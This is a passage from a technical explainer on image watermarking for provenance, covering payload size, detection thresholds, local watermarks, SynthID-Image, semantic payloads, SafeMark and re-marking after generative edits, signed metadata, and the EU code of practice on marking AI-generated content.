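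Longer payloads also make the pattern finer. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) arranges the payload as a grid of blocks covering the image. Each block is 32 pixels wide with 64 bits, but only 8 pixels wide with 1,024 bits. An 8-pixel block is about the size of one position in a common latent grid, so a long payload shifts the signal towards detail that generative editors tend to redraw.

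### Confirming, searching and reading

Suppose a detector decodes 100 bits from an edited image. If an unmarked image produces random bits, the chance that at least $k$ of them match a given message is

$$P(k) = \sum_{i=k}^{100} \binom{100}{i}\, 2^{-100}$$

To confirm one known message with a false-positive rate of at most one in a million, the detector must require at least 74 matching bits, which gives a rate of $8.3 \times 10^{-7}$.

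A service that doesn't know which message to expect can compare the decoded bits with every message it has issued. *The Stable Signature* (2023) gives the combined false-positive rate for $N$ messages as $1 - (1 - P)^N$, or about $N$ times the rate for one. With a million registered messages, keeping the combined rate to one in a million therefore requires a rate of one in a trillion per comparison, which takes 85 matching bits. The threshold rises slowly with the number of messages, reaching 88 bits for a billion.

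Without a list to search, the decoder has to get every bit of the message right after error correction. TrustMark usually uses 61 of its 100 bits for the message, 35 for error correction and 4 for a version number. The code can correct five errors, so the decoder has to read about 95 of the 100 bits correctly.

An image with 80 matching bits therefore passes the first test but fails the other two. The next table shows how often images would pass each test if errors were independent.

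| Test | Matching bits needed | Passed at 95% bit accuracy | At 90% | At 80% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm one known message | 74 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 22% |
| Search a million messages | 85 | 100% | 96% | 13% | 0.04% |
| Read an unknown message | 95 | 62% | 6% | 0.002% | 0% |

The strict search threshold mainly keeps unmarked images from being wrongly matched to a registered message. If a separate detector has already established that an image is marked, the service can choose the closest registered message. When the right message matches 80 bits, the chance that any of the million others matches at least as many is about 0.06%. This assumes the messages look random. If a service numbers its users 1, 2, 3 and so on, neighbouring messages differ in only a few bits, so a few errors can cause the service to identify the wrong user.

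Longer codewords need a smaller share of matching bits for detection. For a false-positive rate of one in a million, the thresholds are 30 of 32 bits, 74 of 100, 167 of 256 and 589 of 1,024. A 16-bit message can't reach that rate, because random bits match all 16 about once in 65,000 tries. With a fixed embedding budget, however, a longer codeword also makes each bit weaker. Once the bits are weak, the two effects roughly cancel, so longer codewords are not automatically easier to detect.

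### Checking the false-positive rate

An error-correcting decoder can find a message in an image that has none. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran TrustMark's decoder on unmarked pictures, each in its original form and after three mild alterations. Depending on the TrustMark variant, the decoder reported a valid codeword at least once for 5.9–15.3% of the pictures. The team attributes this to random bit strings that happen to be close enough to a valid codeword for the decoder to "correct" them. But with this code, that should happen in only about 0.2% of decodings, and the measured rate per decoding was 2–4%, so such coincidences alone don't seem to explain the result.

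When the team instead compared the same decoded bits with an expected message, requiring 74 matches, it found no false positives. Looking up the decoded identifier would also catch nearly all of these errors. If a million records have random 61-bit identifiers, the chance that a random decoded message matches one of them is about four in ten trillion.

The thresholds are valid only if the bits decoded from unmarked images behave like fair coin flips. If a slight decoder bias towards certain bit values makes an unmarked image match a particular message in 55% of bits on average instead of 50%, the false-positive rate at 74 matches rises from less than one in a million to about one in 14,000. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) found that the coin-flip assumption failed for WavMark, an audio watermark.

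The alternative is to measure the false-match rate, but showing that it is very low requires many images. Kazempourradi and colleagues found no false matches in their 85 unmarked images, which shows only that the rate is probably below 4.2%. Demonstrating a rate below 0.1% would require 3,688 independent images without a single false match.

### A message or a pointer to a record

A 61-bit payload can hold the number of a database record that contains a photographer's name, a licence and an editing history, which are too long to fit in the payload itself. C2PA, an industry standard for signed provenance metadata, supports this use of watermarks. The signed record, called a manifest, is normally attached to the file. If a platform strips it, anyone with a copy of the picture can read the identifier from the watermark and look up the manifest in a registry. C2PA calls this link a soft binding.

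When a watermark carries only an identifier, the record it points to can be any length, and the record's owner can correct it after the picture has spread. Short identifiers also leave more of the signal for redundancy. Thirty-four bits are enough to number ten billion images in sequence. Random identifiers need more bits because they can coincide. A million random 32-bit identifiers would contain about 116 matching pairs, while a billion random 61-bit identifiers would probably contain none.

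A short identifier is useless if its registry closes or refuses access, and a false match attaches someone else's history to the picture. A self-contained message works offline, and with enough bits it could include a digital signature that lets anyone check who issued it. Gowal and colleagues expect to need larger payloads partly for this purpose. But a common type of signature takes 512 bits, more than twice the theoretical limit for a faint watermark in a 512×512 image after a moderate diffusion edit, so the short identifier is the realistic choice for pictures that people will edit.

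### How SynthID-Image manages the trade-off

In their October 2025 account of SynthID-Image, Gowal and colleagues adjust the training losses, the alterations used in training and the payload encoding to balance robustness, quality and payload, which they test together after each change.

Another option is to leave some pictures unmarked. Nearly uniform images have little detail in which to hide a signal, and forcing the encoder to keep its changes invisible in them makes the watermark less robust on all images. Basic image statistics are enough to identify these pictures. Skipping them can improve the trade-off for the rest but leaves them without a watermark, so the policy suits a service that has another way to record their origin. Gowal and colleagues present this only as a possibility, and describe SynthID-Image as marking all of Google's AI-generated images.

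SynthID-O, the version offered to outside partners, hides 136 bits in a 512×512 image. It has one output for detection and others for the payload, so the benefit of separating the two tasks can be measured. The tests used 30 ordinary alterations, such as rotation, noise and text overlays. When alterations were combined at their most severe settings, the detection output found 98% of marked images at an average false-positive rate of 0.1%. Detecting the watermark by counting matching payload bits found 92%. Payload bit accuracy in the same test was 89%, or about 14 wrong bits per image, so most messages would have been unreadable without strong error correction.

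Detection averaged 99.98% and bit accuracy 99.6% over all the alterations at random strengths. None of these alterations was an instruction-based edit. The team mentions testing SynthID-Image against weak regeneration models but gives no results showing how much of the payload survives a generative edit.

To set thresholds, Gowal and colleagues compare an image's score with the scores of $n$ unmarked calibration images:

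$$\rho = \frac{1 + \text{number of unmarked images scoring at least as high}}{n + 1}$$

A small $\rho$ means that an unmarked image would rarely score so high. The method needs no coin-flip assumption, but with 10,000 calibration images $\rho$ cannot fall below about one in 10,000. The method also calculates a second value from marked images. When the two values do not give a clear answer, the service can abstain instead of reporting that the watermark is present or absent. It can also abstain when an altered image is compatible with several registered payloads.

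### Watermarks in part of a picture

A local watermark marks one region, such as a product in an advertisement, so that its origin stays readable after someone pastes it into another picture. The smaller area leaves far fewer pixels for each bit of the message. A region covering 3% of a 512×512 image has about 7,900 pixels, which is about 123 per bit for a 64-bit message and 31 per bit for a 256-bit message.

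*What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (Yao, Poór and colleagues, 2026) tested five watermarks on 800 images from four datasets, with 55 transformations. MaskWM (64 bits) and WAM (32 bits) are local by design. The team adapted the other three, OmniGuard, TrustMark and PixelSeal, by confining their changes to a chosen region.

Yao and colleagues report an evidence score as well as bit accuracy because the payloads differ in length. The score is $-\log_{10}$ of the probability that random guessing would match at least as many bits. Matching 75% of the bits gives a score of 2.5 for a 32-bit message and 6.6 for a 100-bit one. A score of 3 corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

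Before any transformation, MaskWM had the best recovery and the lowest fidelity, with a bit accuracy of 97%, an evidence score of 17.1 and a PSNR of 49.5 decibels. WAM had a bit accuracy of 70%, a score of 3.4 and a PSNR of 62.5 decibels. These PSNR values look high because they average over the whole picture. If the watermarked region covers a tenth of the image, the PSNR inside it is 10 decibels lower. The trade-off between recovery and fidelity is also loose across designs. OmniGuard's PSNR was within two decibels of MaskWM's, but its average evidence score was below 3 in every category of ordinary signal distortion.

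Every watermark did better in larger regions, though some gained more than others. On everyday photographs, averaged over all transformations, MaskWM's score rose from 3.8 in regions under 3% of the image to 9.7 in regions of 40–85%, while PixelSeal's rose from 0.4 to 27.4. PixelSeal's 256-bit payload therefore suits a region that covers most of a picture better than a small object. Yao and colleagues suggest varying the number of bits with the size of the region.

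Generative edits damaged watermarks even outside the area they were meant to change. When Stable Diffusion redrew a randomly placed rectangle, all five watermarks fell below a score of 3, and MaskWM's was about 0.3 even when the rectangle did not touch the marked region. Pasting in content from another photograph left MaskWM's score between 9 and 16. Inpainting did more damage because the software passes the whole picture through the model, which slightly alters every pixel. Copying the original pixels back outside the rectangle returned MaskWM's score to 15–17.

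Wu and colleagues found that full-image watermarks nearly always survived a pass through a latent encoder and decoder. A small local watermark may have too little spare signal to survive it. Texture protected watermarks less than designers usually assume. After inpainting, MaskWM's score was 1.5 in the smoothest marked regions and 0.4 in those with the most edges, although an encoder can hide the strongest changes in edges and texture.

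A detector can locate a watermark even when the message is unrecoverable. After a vertical flip, MaskWM still outlined the marked region well, but its bit accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. WAM's outline matched the marked region much better after Stable Diffusion had redrawn that region (an overlap of 0.91) than before (0.29), which suggests that WAM was detecting traces of the edit.

Some of the budget can go towards a second signal for alignment. SyncSeal adds one across the whole picture, which software can use to estimate and undo a rotation or shift. It raised MaskWM's average score after geometric changes from 5.1 to 10.9, but lowered PSNR by 7 decibels for MaskWM and 19 for WAM. It also reduced PixelSeal's recovery, perhaps because the two signals interfere.

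### Comparing watermarks fairly

MaskWM's lead over WAM shows why watermarks should be compared at equal fidelity. MaskWM's PSNR was 13 decibels lower, which means that its changes to the pictures had about 20 times as much energy. The benchmark is a sound guide to the released models at their default settings, but it doesn't show which design uses its energy better. To find out, a tester would adjust the strengths until both watermarks were equally hard to see. Matching their PSNR would only approximate this. In Gowal and colleagues' study, TrustMark-Q and an early version of Video Seal did well on computed quality measures but poorly with human raters.

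A fair comparison also needs equal payloads, because a shorter message leaves more signal for each bit. The evidence score accounts for chance matches but doesn't measure how much of the message can be recovered. A 256-bit watermark with 60% bit accuracy scores about 3, but an ideal code could recover only about seven message bits from it. If two watermarks have different native lengths, a tester can add error correction so that both carry an identifier of the same length, such as 32 bits, and then count how many identifiers are recovered without errors.

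The false-positive rate must also be the same, and the tester should measure it on unmarked images that have gone through the same edits. Gowal and colleagues warn against choosing a new threshold for each type of alteration, because a deployed detector has only one threshold and has no record of how the image was altered. Edited copies of one photograph tend to pass or fail together, so Kazempourradi and colleagues count photographs rather than copies when they calculate margins of error.

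## What a surviving or missing watermark proves

A robust watermark is evidence only of where a picture came from. It is designed to survive changes, so it cannot show that the picture is unaltered or that the source endorses what it now shows.

### A genuine watermark on a false picture

Suppose a photographer publishes a watermarked picture of a mayor shaking hands with a nurse, and someone uses an editing model to replace the nurse with a well-known gang leader. The watermark survives, so a newspaper that checks the edited picture finds the photographer's identifier. The identifier is correct in one sense, because the mayor, the room and the light come from her photograph, but she didn't publish this version and the meeting it shows never took place. If the newspaper's software displays her name beside a green tick, readers will think she photographed that meeting.

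A weaker watermark would have done less harm here, because the edit would have destroyed it. Some watermarks survive this kind of edit, as Gaussian Shading did in Nakra and Wu's tests. SEAL is designed to fail after such edits, but then the edited image can't be traced to the original. A designer who wants to trace the image and also expose the edit needs further evidence of what the original showed.

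### Storing a description of the original scene

*Semantic Watermarking for Malicious Image Manipulation Detection*, a proposal from autumn 2026, puts that evidence in the payload. The watermark holds a compressed description of the original scene instead of an identifier. The method works as follows:

1. The CLIP network turns the original picture into a vector of 512 numbers that represents its content.

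2. A second network, CLIP-VAE, compresses the vector to 100 numbers, which its training keeps centred near zero. The method keeps only their signs, which gives 100 bits, and VINE embeds them in the picture.

3. To check a picture, VINE's decoder reads the bits. Each bit restores one of the 100 numbers to a typical positive or negative value,

   $$\hat{z}_i = \mu_i + s_i\,\sigma_i$$

   where $s_i$ is 1 or −1, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are that number's average and standard deviation in the training data.

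4. CLIP-VAE's decoder turns these values into an estimate of the original 512-number vector. The checker compares the estimate with the CLIP vector of the picture as it is now.

Edits can cause bits to be misread, so the team trained the decoder to tolerate errors by flipping up to ten random bits at a time. The table shows how closely the estimated vector matches the original picture's vector, where 1 is a perfect match. ITQ is an older method of compressing vectors into bits, and the team gave it a similar error-tolerant decoder.

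| Wrong bits out of 100 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-VAE | 0.838 | 0.830 | 0.819 | 0.783 | 0.717 | 0.536 |
| ITQ | 0.845 | 0.830 | 0.812 | 0.763 | 0.698 | 0.537 |

With 50 wrong bits the payload carries no information, but the similarity is 0.54 because the decoder then produces something like an average picture. The useful range of similarity is about 0.54 to 0.84, so roughly 60% of that range remains at 30 wrong bits. CLIP-VAE has a small but real lead over ITQ.

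These errors came from flipping bits at random, not from editing marked pictures. The team reports 8 to 28 wrong bits after InstructPix2Pix edits. Newer editors can do more damage. When Wu and colleagues edited VINE-marked pictures with FLUX.1 Kontext, about 19 bits in 100 were wrong for general photographs, 31 for churches and 40 for bedrooms. The church and bedroom instructions changed the whole type of scene, so the edits that most needed exposing would also have damaged the description most.

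A further network, SDA-Net, turns the comparison into a warning by checking whether an edit has moved the picture towards typical violent or sexual images. SDA-Net sorted test images into normal, violent and sexual with 98% accuracy. This figure doesn't measure how well it detects edits, and it may overstate how well it classifies images because the three categories came from different collections.

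The evidence on edits is a single example. After InstructPix2Pix added violence to a normal picture, it had moved 4.65 units from the original and was 2.3 units closer to the reference point for violence, although SDA-Net still classified it as normal. Watermarking alone had moved it 1.98 units. Without tests on many harmless edits, it is impossible to know how often a change such as a new sky would be flagged in the same way. The paper recommends using the signal only to send pictures to a human reviewer. It also warns that CLIP may miss changes made by adding text to a picture.

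The description fills all 100 bits, which leaves no room for an owner's identifier or error correction. It also differs from picture to picture, so a checker has no expected message to compare it with. An unmarked picture yields 100 arbitrary bits, which the decoder still turns into a scene description even though none was embedded. A short identifier that points to a stored copy of the original would identify the source and allow a more exact comparison, so the scene description is most useful where no registry is available.

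### Training the editor to keep the watermark

A scene description, like any other payload, would be easier to read if the editor left the watermark intact. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues proposed SafeMark, which retrains the editor and leaves the watermark's encoder and decoder unchanged. For each training picture, the original editor makes a reference edit $x_{\text{ref}}$. The editor in training then follows the same instruction from the same random noise to make $x_{\text{edit}}$. Training reduces the loss

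$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{sem}}\,\lVert x_{\text{ref}} - x_{\text{edit}}\rVert_1 + \lambda_{\text{wm}}\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\hat{m}_b - m_b)^2$$

where $m_b$ is one of the payload's $B$ bits and $\hat{m}_b$ is the decoder's estimate of it, between 0 and 1. The loss penalises the editor for departing from the edit it would have made anyway and for making the message harder to read.

For FLUX.1 Kontext, Wu and colleagues added and trained 26 million parameters, about 0.2% of the model's size. These are active only in the last 6 of the model's 28 steps, when the layout of the edit is already settled. In an early test that adapted all 28 steps, the model no longer made some requested changes, such as turning a bedroom into a bamboo room. After training, the model needs neither the watermark decoder nor the message.

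The table shows detection rates after Kontext edits, with the threshold set for 1% false positives. The last column shows how much SafeMark's edits differ from the original editor's.

| Watermark | Pictures | Detected, original editor | Detected, SafeMark | Unmarked pictures detected, SafeMark | LPIPS between the two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | Bedrooms | 23.9% | 100% | 0% | 0.021 |
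| VINE | Churches | 42.2% | 100% | 0% | 0.020 |
| VINE | General photographs | 65.0% | 100% | 0% | 0.058 |
| TrustMark | Bedrooms | 16.1% | 100% | 1.1% | 0.032 |
| TrustMark | Churches | 41.7% | 99.4% | 1.1% | 0.054 |
| TrustMark | General photographs | 60.6% | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0.166 |
| SleeperMark | Bedrooms | 17.8% | 99.4% | 0% | 0.019 |
| SleeperMark | Churches | 33.9% | 100% | 0% | 0.041 |
| SleeperMark | General scenes | 75.0% | 97.8% | 0.6% | 0.104 |

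Detection was almost as high for instructions that were not in the editor's training data, at 96.7–100%. The editor still made the requested changes, and the CLIP match between picture and instruction hardly changed. The main visible damage was to fine texture. In some general scenes, SafeMark softened the requested brush strokes and rain streaks. Giving the reference edit more weight reduced TrustMark's LPIPS on general photographs from 0.166 to 0.062, while detection fell only from 98.9% to 98.3%.

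High detection could also mean that the editor had learned to add its training message to every picture. Unmarked pictures are evidence against this, since at most 1.1% were detected as watermarked after editing, though each set had only 30 pictures. Wu and colleagues also used VINE and TrustMark to mark pictures with new random messages. After editing, an average of 92–98% of the decoded bits matched the new message in most settings, with a maximum of 99%. About 50% matched the training message. The editor therefore preserves the message a picture already carries.

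SafeMark cannot make a watermark more robust than it was before the edit. VINE, for example, was almost entirely lost after a 2-degree rotation even in unedited pictures. With another editor, InstructPix2Pix, SafeMark raised TrustMark's detection on church pictures from 10% to only 61%. Wu and colleagues trained a separate version for each watermark and picture collection, so they have not shown that one editor can preserve many companies' watermarks at once.

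SafeMark would also make cases like the mayor's photograph more common. Some of the test edits turned a church into a skyscraper or a factory, and the original picture's watermark was still detectable.

### Marking the picture again after the edit

An editing service can also keep the payload without retraining its editor, by reading it before the edit and embedding it again in the result. Wu and colleagues compared this re-marking with SafeMark on two older editors, DiffusionCLIP and Eff-Diff. For VINE with Eff-Diff, re-marking gave a bit accuracy of 99.9% and an LPIPS of 0.005, compared with 99.5% and 0.033 for SafeMark. They consider re-marking the better choice for a service that has the watermark's encoder.

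However, the service must then run the encoder and decoder for every edit. The decoder also returns a string of bits from any picture, marked or not. In the tests, re-marking copied the meaningless bits from unmarked pictures exactly, and so gave those pictures a watermark. A service that re-marks pictures therefore needs a reliable way to recognise unmarked ones first. With SafeMark, by contrast, the bits decoded from an unmarked picture before and after the edit agreed in only 53–69% of positions.

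Copying the old message keeps the link to the photographer but does not disclose the edit. The service could write a new message instead. Gu and colleagues point out that a watermark added after an edit identifies the edited content, not the original source. That label is more accurate for the mayor's photograph. The new identifier can point to a record of who edited the picture, what they changed and which identifier the picture carried before. The record preserves the picture's origin without suggesting that the photographer endorses the new version.

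SafeMark and re-marking do not check whether the incoming watermark is genuine. Wu and colleagues made pictures that imitated a valid watermark without using its encoder, and both methods preserved the imitation through the edit. Both methods also require whoever makes or runs the editor to cooperate. Someone who runs an unmodified editor on their own computer can still erase the watermark, intentionally or not.

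### Interpreting a missing watermark

A picture with no detectable watermark may be an ordinary photograph, or it may come from a generator that does not mark its output. It may also have lost its watermark in an edit or a crop, or carry one that the checker's software cannot read.

Editing greatly weakens the evidence from a missing watermark. Suppose half the pictures in a collection come from a service that marks everything it produces, and the detector has a 1% false-positive rate. If the detector finds 99.9% of the marked pictures, a picture without a detected watermark has only a 0.1% chance of having come from that service. Suppose instead that users have edited all the pictures and the detector finds 42% of the watermarks, as it did for VINE in church pictures after ordinary Kontext edits. The chance rises to 37%, not far below the 50% before anyone checked. A detected watermark is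 still strong evidence, because a picture with one has a 98% chance of having come from the service.

A checking tool that finds no watermark should report only that, without calling the picture authentic or free of AI. A missing watermark also does not show that a copy is authorised, because an edit can erase the photographer's identifier.

### Signed metadata, fingerprints and forensic detectors

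Signed metadata can show that a picture has not changed since it was signed. The signer's software computes a hash, a short number that almost certainly changes if any of the image data does. It then uses a private key to sign the hash and details such as the time and the tool used. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, then recompute the hash and check that it matches. A photographer who signs a finished picture also comes close to endorsing it, because the signature covers only that version. The signature does not prove that the scene was real, and it can't be checked once a platform has stripped it from the file.

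In the mayor's case, the surviving watermark leads to the photographer's signed record, whose hash does not match the edited picture. Saving the picture again as a JPEG would also cause a mismatch, so the mismatch alone is not suspicious. But if the record includes a copy of the original, the newspaper can see the nurse in it.

A fingerprint database stores a compact descriptor of each registered picture, one that changes little under compression or resizing, and a checker searches it for a close match. The method doesn't alter the picture, so it has no effect on fidelity and works for photographs published years ago. However, the checker can identify only pictures that someone has registered, and a large edit may change the descriptor too much to match. Accepting looser matches finds more edited copies, but also more unrelated pictures that look similar.

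Forensic detectors look for traces that generative models leave in their output, so they don't need a watermark or a registry. Signs of a generative edit could explain why a watermark is missing, but they would not identify the picture's owner or show whether it started as a photograph.

### What the EU code of practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written by independent experts, describes how to comply. Providers must mark their output whether or not they sign the code. According to the European Commission, this duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre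 Drinker (2026). The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, the maker of FLUX.1 Kontext.

The experts concluded that no single marking technique is yet good enough for content that can spread online. Signatories therefore commit to marking images in at least two layers, with digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The code does not name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, says only C2PA meets the criteria. Fingerprinting is optional and not enough on its own. Forensic detection is also optional, because the experts did not consider it mature enough. A company may switch to a single technique if it can prove that the technique performs at least as well.

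Under the European Commission's code, marks should survive ordinary processing such as recompression, added noise, screenshots, cropping, mirroring, rotation, and printing and scanning, as well as local changes such as blurring a face. Signatories must also assess deliberate attacks, including copying, removal and regeneration. The code sets no minimum detection rate, and its requirements apply to the layers together, as far as is technically feasible. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies use their own. The code's examples of ordinary processing don't include instruction-based editing, so a company could test every one of them without trying the kind of edit that destroyed most of the watermarks in Wu and colleagues' bedroom pictures.

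Two provisions should make results easier to interpret. Detection tools have to show, where feasible, whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or forensic analysis. By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to make their watermark detectors work together, for instance by adding a publicly readable mark that shows which detector to use. This would reduce the number of watermarks missed because someone used the wrong software.

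Signatories to the code commit to preserving metadata marks already in an uploaded picture where feasible, but they make no such commitment for watermarks. They must also mark whatever their own systems generate or manipulate, and the code encourages them to record the type of edit. If someone used a signatory's editor to replace the nurse with the gang leader, the new picture should carry the service's own watermark and signed metadata, plus any of the photographer's metadata marks that the service could keep. The edit could still erase the photographer's watermark. If it did, and a platform later stripped the metadata, a checker could learn from the service's watermark that AI had altered the picture, but not whose photograph it had been.
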